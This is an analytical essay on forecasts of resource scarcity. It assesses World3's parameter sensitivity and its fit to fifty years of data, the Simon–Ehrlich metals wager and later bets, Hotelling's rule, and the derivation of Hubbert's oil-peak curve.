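The shape of the extraction cost curve has little effect on the timing. International Futures' *Resources and Reserves*, part of the guide to another global model, uses a gentler curve for energy, with costs doubling when half the resource base is left and quadrupling when a quarter is left. If World3's 5 percent capital share rose in this way, investment would still cover depreciation until only 12 percent of the stock remained, instead of 33 percent. But with use growing by 4 percent a year, the world would reach that point just six years later. Turner reports a similar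 result from the 1974 sensitivity tests, in which even large errors in the capital share made little difference to when costs rose.

The growth rate affects the date much more. At 2 percent growth a year, about the rate for copper use since 1970, the turning point in the standard run would move from 2021 to 2043 with no change in the stock.

Small errors can also change the growth rate itself. In 1976 P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh reported that altering three of World3's parameters by 10 percent in 1975 averted the population collapse. The worked example above shows how this could happen. If each dollar of output needs 10 percent more capital, capital wears out 10 percent sooner, and consumers take 10 percent more of output, industry's initial growth falls from 4.6 percent a year to 1.5, and its doubling time rises from about 15 years to 47.

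This result counts against the claim by Meadows and colleagues that the model's type of behaviour is insensitive to the numbers, but it does not refute the book's argument, because they recommended slower growth as the way to avoid collapse. Nobody knew the average life of the world's factories to within 10 percent. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel 2023) fitted a later version of World3 to recent data, and the life of industrial capital was among the parameters that changed most, although the model still produced a collapse.

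Donella Meadows later doubted parts of the structure too. In *Groping in the Dark* (1982), a book on the first decade of global models, she listed the assumptions that she thought most dubious and that affected the results. One was the fixed ratio of capital to output. Another was that investment gets whatever output is left after consumption, services and farming. In the worked example, consumers still take 43 percent of output while industry collapses. If they took 33 percent instead, industry would keep growing until 28 percent of the resources were left. But with resource use growing by 4 percent a year, that would delay the decline by less than two years.

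*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) restates the general objection that nobody can realistically determine all of World3's parameters. Its figures of hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters seem too high for a model of 149 equations, but the parameters are still hard to determine. The paper also gives the supporters' reply that most runs end in collapse under varying assumptions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run uses the same equations for depletion, pollution and investment, and an error in those would affect every run.

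### When depletion would work this way

Depletion could stop industrial growth as it does in World3 only if industry used up resources faster than discoveries and better mining added to them. Extraction would also have to become more expensive for resources as a whole, or for one that industry could not do without. A shortage of tin alone would not stop growth if manufacturers could use aluminium or plastic instead.

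The model's fast collapse happens only if demand responds weakly to rising costs, so that industry keeps expanding its use of resources until the cost of obtaining them is already using up its investment. If buyers cut back early, extraction costs would rise slowly enough for companies to replace old equipment and develop other materials.

Before industrial output peaked, mining and drilling would visibly take a growing share of the world's industrial capital, from 5 percent to 10 and then 20. Higher prices for a few metals or a few years of expensive oil would not be enough to show that this was happening.

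## World3 compared with fifty years of data

Meadows and colleagues calibrated World3 with data from 1900 to 1970, so later data provide an independent check on it. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found that the standard run was closest to what happened. Gaya Herrington later found that two other scenarios fitted better. Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues in Cologne then adjusted the model to fit the data and concluded that a collapse would come between 2024 and 2030.

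All three studies measured error with the normalised root mean square deviation. Calculating it means squaring the gap between the model's figure and the real one at each date, averaging the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the average real figure. A deviation of 0.2 means that the model was typically wrong by about 20 percent of that average.

### Turner and the standard run

In 2008 Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The comparison covered population, birth and death rates, pollution, the share of resources left, and food, services and industrial output per person. Some of these have no direct measure, so Turner used literacy and electricity consumption as proxies for services, and carbon dioxide in the air as a proxy for pollution.

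The standard run fitted the data best, with a deviation below 20 percent for everything except the death rate. In 2000 it was within about 5 percent of the real figure for food per person and 15 percent for industrial output per person. Two scenarios with more optimistic assumptions fitted worse. "Comprehensive technology" assumes almost unlimited resources, recycling, pollution control and doubled crop yields. "Stabilized world" adds two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial growth.

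That is a good result for thirty-year projections. Turner also used it to rebut the common claim that the book had predicted a collapse by 2000, because the economy was still growing in 2000 in every scenario. For the same reason, data up to 2000 could not show whether a collapse would follow.

The resource data were the least informative. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy, with an original stock estimated at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules. This left between 76 and 91 percent in 2000, a range wide enough to include all three scenarios. Even on the lower estimate, the world had not reached the point at which extraction costs in World3 start to rise and bring on the collapse.

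Turner extended the comparison to 2010 and again found the standard run closest to the data. The abstract of *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (Turner 2012) said the scenario led to global collapse by about 2015. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) put the first sign, a sharp fall in industrial output per person, at about 2015, although the industrial data stopped at 2007. In a blog post also titled *Is global collapse imminent?* (Quiggin 2014), the economist John Quiggin called this "a pretty big call" because 2015 was less than four months away.

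The sharp fall did not happen. Nebel and colleagues found slower growth but no turning point in industrial data published eight years after the predicted date.

Turner had also looked for the mechanism of collapse in the oil industry, using the ratio of energy produced to energy used in extraction. If machinery everywhere uses about the same energy per dollar of capital, the share of capital needed for extraction is roughly one divided by this ratio. Estimated ratios of 10 to 20 for oil gave a share of 5 to 10 percent, close to World3's figure when half the resources are left.

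This agreement covers only the beginning of the cost curve. World3's industry stops growing at a share of 42 percent, which Turner's conversion equates to a ratio of about 2.4. An economy with a ratio of 10 is far from that point, and its costs will not necessarily follow the rest of the curve.

Turner considered that shale oil and other new sources might keep costs down. In a run where extraction stayed cheap until about 10 percent of the resources were left, growth resumed after a brief pause around 2015. Industrial output then began to fall around 2030, faster than it had in the standard run. Cheap shale oil could explain why the decline did not begin around 2015, but supporters who use this explanation have to give up the original date.

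### Two other scenarios fit better

Herrington's study began as a Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), written under an earlier surname and supervised by Turner. The study used the 2004 version of World3, which adds measures of human welfare and of the ecological footprint, an estimate of how much of nature's productive capacity people use. It also added the run with doubled resources and a pollution crisis, now called "business as usual 2".

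Branderhorst counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, allowing ties and requiring both the level and the recent trend to be roughly right. For ten variables, the comprehensive technology scenario came closest seven times, doubled resources six, the standard run four and stabilized world three. For two variables, no scenario met both requirements.

The standard run lost its lead even without the newer model, when Branderhorst repeated Turner's comparison using the 1972 scenarios and more recent data. In Turner's 2014 paper, the standard run was closest to the data for six variables and comprehensive technology for three. In Branderhorst's comparison, the standard run was closest for three and comprehensive technology for four.

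All four scenarios fitted the data well, which matters more than their ranking. Pollution was the only variable whose deviation clearly exceeded 20 percent, and it did so in every scenario. Because the data fit all four, they cannot be used to determine which outcome to expect, and the outcomes range from collapse in two scenarios to a moderate decline in one and a stable world with high welfare in another.

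In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), a Club of Rome summary for the public, Herrington called the close fit a testament to World3's accuracy. She added that the data could not yet distinguish between the two best-fitting scenarios, because they diverge significantly only after 2020. Growth stops in both, so she expected it to halt within two decades. But the agreement between the two scenarios is evidence for a halt only if the data favour them over scenarios in which growth continues.

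### Fitting the model to the data

Nebel and colleagues looked for the values of 35 parameters that would make the 2004 model best match eight data series from the past fifty years. They started from the scenario with doubled resources. A computer program tried 60 values for each parameter, initially between 50% and 150% of its starting value. It kept the single change that most reduced the total error, then repeated the search.

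The total is a weighted average that gives population the most weight because its data are the most reliable. It fell from 0.3318 in the standard run to 0.2719 in the recalibrated model, an improvement of 18 percent.

| Series | Standard run | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
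| Nonrenewable resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |

Some of these errors look very large because Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates instead of levels for industry, food, pollution, resources and services. A deviation of 1.1 for food means that the typical error in its growth rate was larger than the average growth rate. A model can make errors of that size and still stay close to the actual level for decades.

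The fit improved most for industry, pollution and services. It worsened slightly for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. A forecast of collapse through resource depletion would be more convincing if the fit for resources had improved.

Several of the fitted values are also hard to believe. Fitting raised the labour participation fraction from 0.75 to 1.02. In the equations that WorldDynamics lists, this fraction multiplies the number of people aged 15 to 64, so the labour force would be larger than the population of that age. Fitting also raised the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116, and fifty years of data can hardly establish a delay that long.

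Nebel and colleagues reported that their largest change was to the average life of industrial capital, which they raised from 2 years to 15.24. However, Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, which documents the original equation, gives a default of 14 years. According to OpenModelica, the same software library includes the footprint and welfare measures from 2004, so the newer model probably kept the 14-year default.

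The figure of 2 may have come from another row, since Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp* gives 2 years as the default life of farm inputs. Nebel and colleagues cannot have run the standard scenario with a two-year factory life, because industry would have lost half its capital every year while investing only about 12 percent, and would have collapsed at once. Measured from 14 years, the change is about 9 percent, so factory life was not among the parameters that changed most.

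The recalibrated curves can still match past data because unrealistic parameter values can offset one another, but those values become a problem when the curves are extended into the future. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Think before you fit*, a guide to modelling in biology, that parameters the data barely constrain can undermine predictions beyond the period used for fitting. Two sets of values may fit the same fifty years of data but produce different forecasts.

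### Testing a fall with data from the rise

In World3, the size of the resource stock determines when depletion stops growth, but it is one of the hardest parameters to estimate from past growth. Industry, food and population follow the same path whether the model starts with the standard stock or twice as much, until extraction costs start to rise.

Nebel and colleagues represented resources by fossil fuel consumption, which measures how much the world uses each year. This rate alone does not show how much is left.

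Their tests show that the data constrain the resource stock only loosely. When the search began with the standard stock, it ended at a slightly smaller one. When it began with twice the standard stock, it ended between the standard and doubled values, with a slightly smaller error. The published model has 30 percent more resources than the standard run. If use grows by 4 percent a year, the extra resources delay depletion by less than seven years, which helps explain why the new peaks are so close to the old ones.

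Turner argued that the fit could still be trusted because World3's sectors all affect one another, so a serious flaw in one should produce errors in the others. That is a fair argument, and matching several variables at once is harder than matching one. But Turner's own population figures show that errors can also cancel out. The model's population was accurate although its birth and death rates were both wrong, because the real rates had both fallen faster than the model's.

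The comparisons also lack a simple benchmark. Turner and Branderhorst compared World3's scenarios with one another, and Nebel and colleagues compared them with a version they had refitted. Most of the series rose fairly smoothly after 1970, so extrapolating earlier trends might have done nearly as well. The evidence for World3 would be stronger if it correctly predicted a change of direction that extrapolation would miss.

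By the last years in Branderhorst's data, food per person and human welfare had begun to fall in the standard run, and the death rate had begun to rise. In reality, food per person and welfare were still rising, and the death rate was still falling. The standard run therefore did badly on the closest these comparisons come to a test of the decline. The test is rough, because the food data ended in 2013 and the curves could be only a few years early.

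Defenders reply that the collapse still occurs when the parameters are changed, and Nebel and colleagues found it in all their alternative calibrations. Turner repeated the 1976 test in which small changes to three parameters had seemed to avert the collapse, and found that the changes only postponed it. With those changes, industrial output per person stayed level for decades before it fell.

This reply supports the general warning about growth more than it supports any specific date for collapse. If changing three parameters by 10 percent can postpone a collapse by decades, a model whose parameters are uncertain by at least that much cannot predict a collapse to a six-year window.

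### The 2024 to 2030 window

Nebel and colleagues nevertheless wrote that an interconnected collapse "occurring between 2024 and 2030 is caused by resource depletion, not pollution". In the recalibrated model, industrial output peaks around 2023, the year they published, followed by food a few years later and then population.

The same paper warns that the timing of the peak is unreliable and the model's equations may no longer hold once a collapse begins. Some readers have still treated the window as a forecast. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025), Ugo Bardi, a longtime defender of *The Limits to Growth*, repeated that models are not predictions, but presented the recalibration as showing a cliff "right in front of us".

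Nebel and colleagues thought the decline might already be visible. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, began to fall after 2019, and its education component fell in 2021. The world death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Covid-19 is an obvious explanation for much of this, and they acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short crises.

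Life expectancy and human development recovered after the pandemic. If their declines had been the first signs of a collapse, they should have continued. By United Nations estimates, world life expectancy fell from about 72.6 years in 2019 to 71 in 2021, then rose above 73 in 2023. The Human Development Index reached a record high in 2023, although it has grown more slowly than before the pandemic.

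Industrial and food production have not gone into lasting decline either. World industrial output fell in 2020 and recovered in 2021. Growth was slow, but by 2024 output per person was above its 2019 level. Farmers harvested about 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2025, a record and roughly a tenth more than in 2019, while population grew by about 6 percent. Energy demand and copper mining also rose in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an industrial economy already in decline.

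These figures cover at most the first two years of the window, so they are stronger evidence against the early signs than against the collapse. For the forecast to be confirmed by 2030, industrial output per person would have to fall steeply for several years without recovering as it did after the 2020 drop, and food per person would have to start falling too. Population is a poor test because even in the original standard run it peaks only in about 2030.

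Even if a collapse matched the date in World3, its cause would need checking, because war, a pandemic or climate damage could also bring one on. If depletion were responsible, mines and oil fields would be taking a rapidly growing share of the world's capital and energy, and raw materials would stay expensive even as demand for them fell.

If industrial output and food per person in 2030 are at or above their 2024 levels, the forecast will have failed. This would not refute World3, because assuming a larger resource stock would move the collapse to a later date, as the recalibration moved it after 2015. A gradual slowdown would be harder to interpret, because growth also levels off in the stabilized world scenario, which has no collapse.

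## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and prices as a test of scarcity

World3 contains no prices, and its latest projected collapse date cannot be tested before 2030. Julian Simon wanted a quicker test. He offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted in 1980, for less money and over ten years.

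### The contract and the cheque

Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would compare the value of the same quantities with the original $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals were worth more, and Ehrlich would pay it if they were worth less.

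All five metals had become cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07 with a sheet of metal prices but no note, according to *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014), a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book about the wager.

Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats the payment as a fall of $576 in a basket worth $1,000, or 58 percent. That is too much, because the same article has copper only about 20 percent cheaper, and nickel and chromium only slightly cheaper. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives an average real fall of 36 percent. This matches the cheque if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. US consumer prices had risen by 58 percent, so metals that kept pace with inflation would have been worth $1,580. The payment implies that they were worth about $1,004:

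$1,580 − $1,004 = $576

The table shows roughly how much each metal contributed, using annual average prices. The figures for chromium, tin and tungsten come from USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013), and those for copper from MetalCharts' *Copper Price in 1980* and *Copper Price in 1990*. Nickel prices are averages from the London Metal Exchange.

| Metal | 1980 price | 1990 price | Change in dollars | Change after inflation | Ehrlich owes (1990 dollars) |
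|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, per pound | $0.99 | $1.21 | +22% | −23% | $73 |
| Chromium metal, per tonne | $7,682 | $6,575 | −14% | −46% | $146 |
| Nickel, per pound | $2.96 | $4.02 | +36% | −14% | $46 |
| Tin, per pound | $8.46 | $3.86 | −54% | −71% | $226 |
| Tungsten, per 20 pounds of oxide | $130 | $61 | −53% | −70% | $223 |

Each figure in the last column is 1.59 (the factor by which average consumer prices rose) minus the ratio of the 1990 price to the 1980 price, all multiplied by $200. The column adds up to $714, more than Ehrlich paid, because the bettors used September quotations, which for chromium fell only from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound. The tungsten figures also switch from ore concentrate to a refined product in 1989. Tin accounted for the largest part of the loss for Ehrlich's side on either set of prices.

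Before correction for inflation, the prices of chromium, tin and tungsten fell, while those of copper and nickel rose. Two studies of the bet, *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025), incorrectly state that all five fell. The size of the cheque shows that the basket kept its value in dollars. Since tin had lost more than half of its value, at least one other metal must have risen.

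### Why the five prices fell

Tin was expensive in 1980 even though the International Tin Council, a cartel of producing and consuming countries, had tried to limit its price. The council sold tin from a stockpile when the price was high and bought it when the price was low, but the stockpile was too small to stop the price climbing during the inflation of the 1970s. When the recession of 1981 and 1982 cut demand, the council borrowed heavily to buy more tin and keep the price up, and in late 1985 it reached its credit limit. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the average price fell from $5.96 a pound in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986. New mines in Brazil, and the use of aluminium and plastic packaging instead of tinplate, had already weakened the market.

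The price of tungsten fell because the same recession cut demand while China was increasing its exports. Copper miners had expanded in the late 1970s, so their capacity was near a peak when the recession arrived, and prices stayed low for five years. About a third of US copper mining shut down at first. By 1987 so little new capacity had opened that copper became scarce again, which is why its price in dollars was higher in 1990 than in 1980.

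Demand for nickel and chromium depends on demand for stainless steel. An unexpected surge in stainless steel demand raised the price of nickel from $1.60 a pound at the start of 1987 to $8.17 in April 1988, almost double the 1980 average after adjusting for inflation. If the bet had ended in 1988, Ehrlich would have won comfortably on nickel. Then the Soviet Union sold more nickel to the West, more scrap came on to the market, and makers of ferrochromium, the chromium alloy that steelworks use, built too many plants.

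Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) attributes the lower prices mainly to technological advances. The USGS history gives far more weight to recessions, the collapse of the tin cartel and new exporters. Substitution and cheaper production helped Simon, but so did events during those ten years that neither man's theory covered.

### Other decades

Kiel and colleagues recalculated the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998, each time buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. He would also have won 59.5 percent of the 84 possible 25-year bets. The real bet fell in one of his 15 worst decades, and his best decade was 1998 to 2008, when China's growth pushed prices up.

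Daniel McClintick and Ross Emmett had reached a result more favourable to Simon in 2005. They divided the twentieth century into ten decades and found that he would have won the bet by large margins in five of them, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

The two findings are compatible. The century McClintick and Emmett studied ended before the boom of the 2000s, which Kiel and colleagues included. The 99 bets in Kiel and colleagues' study also overlap. For example, a bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1951 to 1961. Ehrlich can therefore win several bets in a row because of a single boom, and the 99 results contain little more information than eleven separate decades would.

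Buying equal dollar amounts of each metal also favours Ehrlich when prices are volatile. If someone buys $200 worth of each of two metals, and one doubles in price while the other halves, the $400 purchase is now worth $500. If both prices then returned to their starting points, neither would have risen overall, so an average gain of 12.8 percent is poor evidence of a rising trend.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the wager as a financial trade in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals short, so he would profit if their prices fell. Using only what each man could have known in 1980, they found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his portfolio carefully. This finding is a judgement on Ehrlich as an investor and is weaker evidence of whether the world was short of metal.

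The starting date mattered because metal prices had risen so much in the 1970s. Tin went from $1.74 a pound in 1970 to $8.46 in 1980, more than doubling after inflation, so the bet began near the peak. The choice of product also mattered. Between 1980 and 1989, ferrochromium rose by 66 percent in dollars, well ahead of inflation, while pure chromium metal fell by 15 percent. If the bet had ended in 1989, a year early, whether Ehrlich won on chromium would have depended on which of the two the contract named.

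### Prices since 1900

Booms and cartels affect prices less over a century. In her Our World in Data article, Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately in each decade since 1900 and found that Simon and Ehrlich would have split the wins about evenly. She also found that the real prices of the five metals had changed little since 1900, except perhaps chromium's. Over the same period, the world's yearly output of copper grew 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold.

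Copper mining increased 40-fold without making copper much more expensive, which is much better evidence for Simon than the bet itself. If depletion had outweighed the factors that lower prices, the price of copper should have risen a lot.

The economist David Jacks maintains a broader index of 42 commodities, which Kirchner used to extend the wager to 2024. The index was lower in real terms that year than in 1980, and of the five metals only copper and chromium were higher. Simon would have won a bet that started in 1900 and ended at any time in the next 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel, of the five, were below their 1900 prices. Jacks also finds a modest upward trend in the whole index since 1950. Even a doubling over 124 years would be a rise of less than 0.6 percent a year, which is too slow for the shortages Ehrlich had in mind.

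Copper now costs roughly 40 percent more in real terms than when the bet began. *Metals retreat amid Iran conflict and lingering rate-hike concerns* (Chen, 2026) lists it at $5.64 a pound, while the 1980 average is worth about $4 in today's money.

All these comparisons depend on the deflator, the index that converts old dollars into new ones. Ritchie, Kiel and colleagues, and the bettors all used the US consumer price index. Many economists think it has overstated inflation, because it is slow to account for improvements in the things people buy. If the error were half a percentage point a year, the 36 percent fall of the 1980s would have been 33 percent, and Simon would still have won easily. But over 124 years, the same error would mean that a price that looks flat had risen by more than 80 percent.

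Simon's followers prefer to divide prices by wages, which shows how long people must work to buy a given amount of metal. On this measure, Human Progress finds that the five metals became on average 546 percent more abundant for blue-collar workers between 1900 and 2022, so an hour's pay bought about six and a half times as much. But wages rose mostly because of progress outside mining. A metal whose price matched inflation would count as more abundant wherever real wages grew. Dividing by wages is a good test of whether scarcity is making people poorer, and it has not, but it cannot show whether depletion is making metal harder to produce.

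### From scarcity to price

For Ehrlich's forecast to come true, depletion had to raise the cost of metal by more than better methods, new supply and substitutes lowered it. Prices had to follow costs closely enough for the increase to show within ten years. Buyers in 1980 also had to be unaware that the increase was coming. Metal is easy to store, so if traders had expected a severe shortage by 1990, they would have bought early and driven up the 1980 price, making the later rise smaller.

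When the prices fell, at least one of these assumptions had failed, but the result alone could not show which. For tin, the assumed link between price and cost is an obvious candidate, because the price came to depend on the cartel's purchases in the early 1980s and fell by more than a third once they stopped. Simon's supporters have a similar problem, because a falling price shows that a metal is becoming less scarce only if nothing else pushed the price down, and many other factors pushed metal prices down in the 1980s.

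Donella Meadows (1991) reported a more radical objection, that prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. On this view, Ehrlich should have bet on ore grade or on the capital needed to produce a tonne of metal. Capital per tonne would have been a good choice, because its rise brings about the collapse in World3. Ore grade is more ambiguous, because companies also mine poorer rock when better technology makes it profitable.

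### Hotelling's rule

Economists do have a theory of how the price of an exhaustible resource should behave. The American economist Harold Hotelling published it in 1931, and it starts from a choice that every mine owner faces. She can dig up a tonne of ore now, sell it and put the profit in the bank, or she can leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the profit per tonne is going to grow more slowly than money in the bank, she should dig now. If it is going to grow faster, she should wait. When all owners reason like this, their decisions push prices to the point where neither choice is better, and there the profit per tonne grows at the rate of interest:

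p(t) − c(t) = (p(0) − c(0)) × e^(rt)

Here p is the price of a tonne, c is the cost of extracting one more tonne, r is the rate of interest and t is the time in years. The difference between p and c is the value of ore in the ground, which economists call scarcity rent.

Under the rule, the price itself would rise at the rate of interest only if extraction cost nothing, though the rule is often misread as predicting such a rise in general. Suppose a metal sells for $100 and costs $80 to extract, leaving its owner a rent of $20, and that interest is 5 percent. After ten years the rent should be $33. If extraction still costs $80, the price will be $113, a rise of only 1.2 percent a year. If better methods cut the cost by 2 percent a year, extraction will cost about $65.50 and the price will have fallen to $98.50. Simon would win a bet on that price even though ore in the ground had become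 65 percent more valuable. On the same assumptions, the rent would be $244 and the price $273 by the fiftieth year.

A decade of falling prices is therefore consistent with eventual scarcity, as in the 1972 chromium simulation. A century of flat prices is harder to reconcile with eventual scarcity, because in the same example the rent would have grown nearly 150-fold at 5 percent interest.

Actual prices seldom follow the rule, mainly because it assumes that owners know how much ore exists and what it will cost to extract. Discoveries keep adding to the known stock, and each large one lowers the value of ore already found. For most metals, so much ore is available that the rent is small and the price mainly reflects the cost of mining. Owners also cannot speed up or slow down extraction as freely as Hotelling assumed. A mine takes years to build, and once a company has paid for it, closing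 it to wait for a better price is expensive. An owner who fears that a government will seize the mine has reason to dig quickly whatever the interest rate.

### Ehrlich's reply and the second wager

Simon argued that shortages correct themselves, because a higher price rewards anyone who finds more of a material or a way to do without it, and a larger population contains more people who might. Legal Planet gives the example of Bakelite, an early plastic that replaced expensive ivory in billiard balls. Simon never claimed that this would happen within a fixed time, and the economist David Henderson wrote on Econlib that Simon always admitted he could lose such a bet. In 1996 Simon bet David South, a forestry professor, that the real price of timber would fall over five years. He conceded and paid after one year.

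Ehrlich did not accept that he had been wrong about anything important. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far. Meadows reported that Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive, but was more worried about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do.

Ehrlich had a point about damage. Nobody buys or sells a stable climate, so its loss does not show up in the price of copper. But the forecast about metals, which his side had chosen, was still wrong. He later conceded this to a friend of thirty years who wrote the Legal Planet article, saying that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets drive commodity prices down.

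Simon offered to bet again, for $20,000. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed instead to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. The trends included global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, the area of tropical forest, the fish catch per person, deaths from AIDS and the gap between rich and poor.

Simon declined. He compared Ehrlich and Schneider's offer to a bet on the state of the track at the next Olympics, whereas he was willing to bet on how well the athletes would perform. He suggested measures of human welfare instead, such as life expectancy and food supply. The two sides never agreed on terms, and Simon died in 1998.

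Simon would have lost on 11 of Ehrlich's 15 trends, but Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes an assessment that he would have clearly won on his own welfare measures. Both results can be true, because people can live longer while the atmosphere warms. Some of the 15 trends were also doubtful signs of harm. For example, firewood per person may fall because families cannot find enough or because they now cook with gas.

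### Two bets on oil in 2010

Later bets were on the price of oil. In October 2000, when a barrel cost about $30, the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet South $1,000 that the real price would fall to $25 by 2010. Oil was at $81 in January 2010, and Madjd-Sadjadi paid.

The better-known bet had the opposite outcome. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker who believed that Saudi oil production was close to its peak, told the *New York Times* columnist John Tierney that the price of oil, then about $65 a barrel, would more than triple within five years. Simmons bet $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Tierney, who had written about the Simon–Ehrlich wager in 1990, took the other side with Simon's widow, Rita Simon.

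Oil averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues who handled his affairs agreed that he had lost. Even at the record high of July 2008, oil had cost only about $130 in 2005 dollars, so his forecast failed by a wide margin. Yet the real price had risen by about 9 percent in five years, so Simmons would have won under the rules of the 1980 wager, which required only that the price beat inflation.

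## The Hubbert curve and United States oil

Simmons expected $200 oil because he thought Saudi production was about to peak. Forecasts of a peak in oil production go back to Hubbert, who told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956 that United States output would peak in about 1965, or about 1970 if the country had a third more oil than he thought. Output peaked in 1970, fell for most of the next four decades, and has been above its 1970 level since 2018.

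### Deriving the curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, began with two facts about any resource of fixed size. Yearly output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of yearly output equals the total amount ever extracted. Many curves fit these facts, and the simplest comes from the logistic equation, which the Belgian demographer Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century to describe population growth. Hubbert derived this curve for oil in *Techniques of Prediction as Applied to the Production of Oil and Gas* (1982).

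Let Q be all the oil extracted so far, U the ultimate recovery and r a growth rate. Then

yearly output = rQ(1 − Q/U)

The bracket is the share of the oil not yet produced. It is close to 1 when the industry is young, so Q grows at a rate of nearly r a year, and it falls to zero as Q approaches U. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* treats Q as a rough measure of the size of the oil economy, including its equipment and customers, and this size drives growth. The bracket then represents the increasing difficulty of extraction.

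To find the peak, multiply out the right-hand side to get rQ − rQ²/U. Its slope with respect to Q is r − 2rQ/U, which is zero when Q = U/2. Putting U/2 back into the equation gives the highest yearly output:

r × U/2 × 1/2 = rU/4

Solving the equation for time gives Q = U / (1 + e^(−r(t − T))), where T is the year of the peak. Output rises and falls symmetrically around T. Hubbert thought real output could be less regular, and wrote that it could pass through "one or several maxima". He chose the logistic equation because it is the simplest one in which output is zero at both ends.

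### The forecast of 1956

In 1956 Hubbert assumed a total and drew the curve by hand, without using this equation. Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil, had estimated that the land area of the United States would yield 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion to allow for better recovery and added 20 billion for offshore fields.

Hubbert drew his graph on a grid in which each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels, so his estimated total of 150 billion filled six rectangles. The country had already used just over two. Output was 2.4 billion barrels a year and still rising, and the decline had to be gradual because old fields run down slowly. With fewer than four rectangles left, Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that did not peak in about 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels to the total, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas, one of the country's largest,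 delayed the peak only to about 1970.

Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* puts the top of this second curve at 3 billion barrels a year. The equation gives the growth rate that this implies:

3 = r × 200 / 4, so r = 0.06, or 6 percent

By the start of 1956 Americans had extracted 52.4 billion barrels (Q). With r at 6 percent and U at 200 billion, the equation gives an output of 2.3 billion barrels for that year, close to the real figure. The time left until the peak is ln(U/Q − 1)/r, or about 17 years, which puts the peak in 1973. The peak of Hubbert's freehand curve was within about three years of that date.

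Hubbert later calculated that even a total of 300 billion barrels would have delayed the peak only until about 1978. As with the exponential index, extra oil does not last long while output is growing, so the date of the peak was fairly easy to forecast without knowing the total. The total matters much more to what happens after the peak.

### The forecast of 1962

Within five years of Hubbert's talk, published estimates of the total had risen as high as 590 billion barrels. The USGS supplied that figure through Vincent McKelvey, who later proposed the chart that separates reserves from resources. If it was right, output would not peak until nearly 2000. So when Hubbert wrote an energy report for the National Academy of Sciences, which was advising President Kennedy, he looked for a method that did not rely on anyone's estimate of the total.

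Hubbert explained in 1982 that he had added proved reserves to past output to get the total oil discovered so far. Since 1925, cumulative output had followed cumulative discoveries about ten and a half years behind. Discoveries had been most rapid in about 1957, which implied that output would peak in the late 1960s. A logistic curve fitted to the discoveries gave an ultimate recovery of 170 billion barrels for the lower 48 states (all except Alaska and Hawaii) and their offshore waters, with a growth rate, r, of 6.87 percent a year. From these numbers he later calculated a peak of 2.92 billion barrels a year in mid-1967.

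This method works only if the latest peak in discoveries is also the last. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's Unreliability-1* points out that most discovery curves have several peaks, and asks what Hubbert would have predicted in 1935 or 1945, after steep falls in American discoveries. Drilling records gave him a partial answer, because they showed a decline that a temporary lull in drilling would not have caused. Exploratory drilling found 200 to 300 barrels per foot over the first 400 million feet, but fewer than nine per foot by the late 1970s.

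### Estimating the total from a straight line

Dividing both sides of the logistic equation by Q gives

yearly output / Q = r − (r/U) × Q

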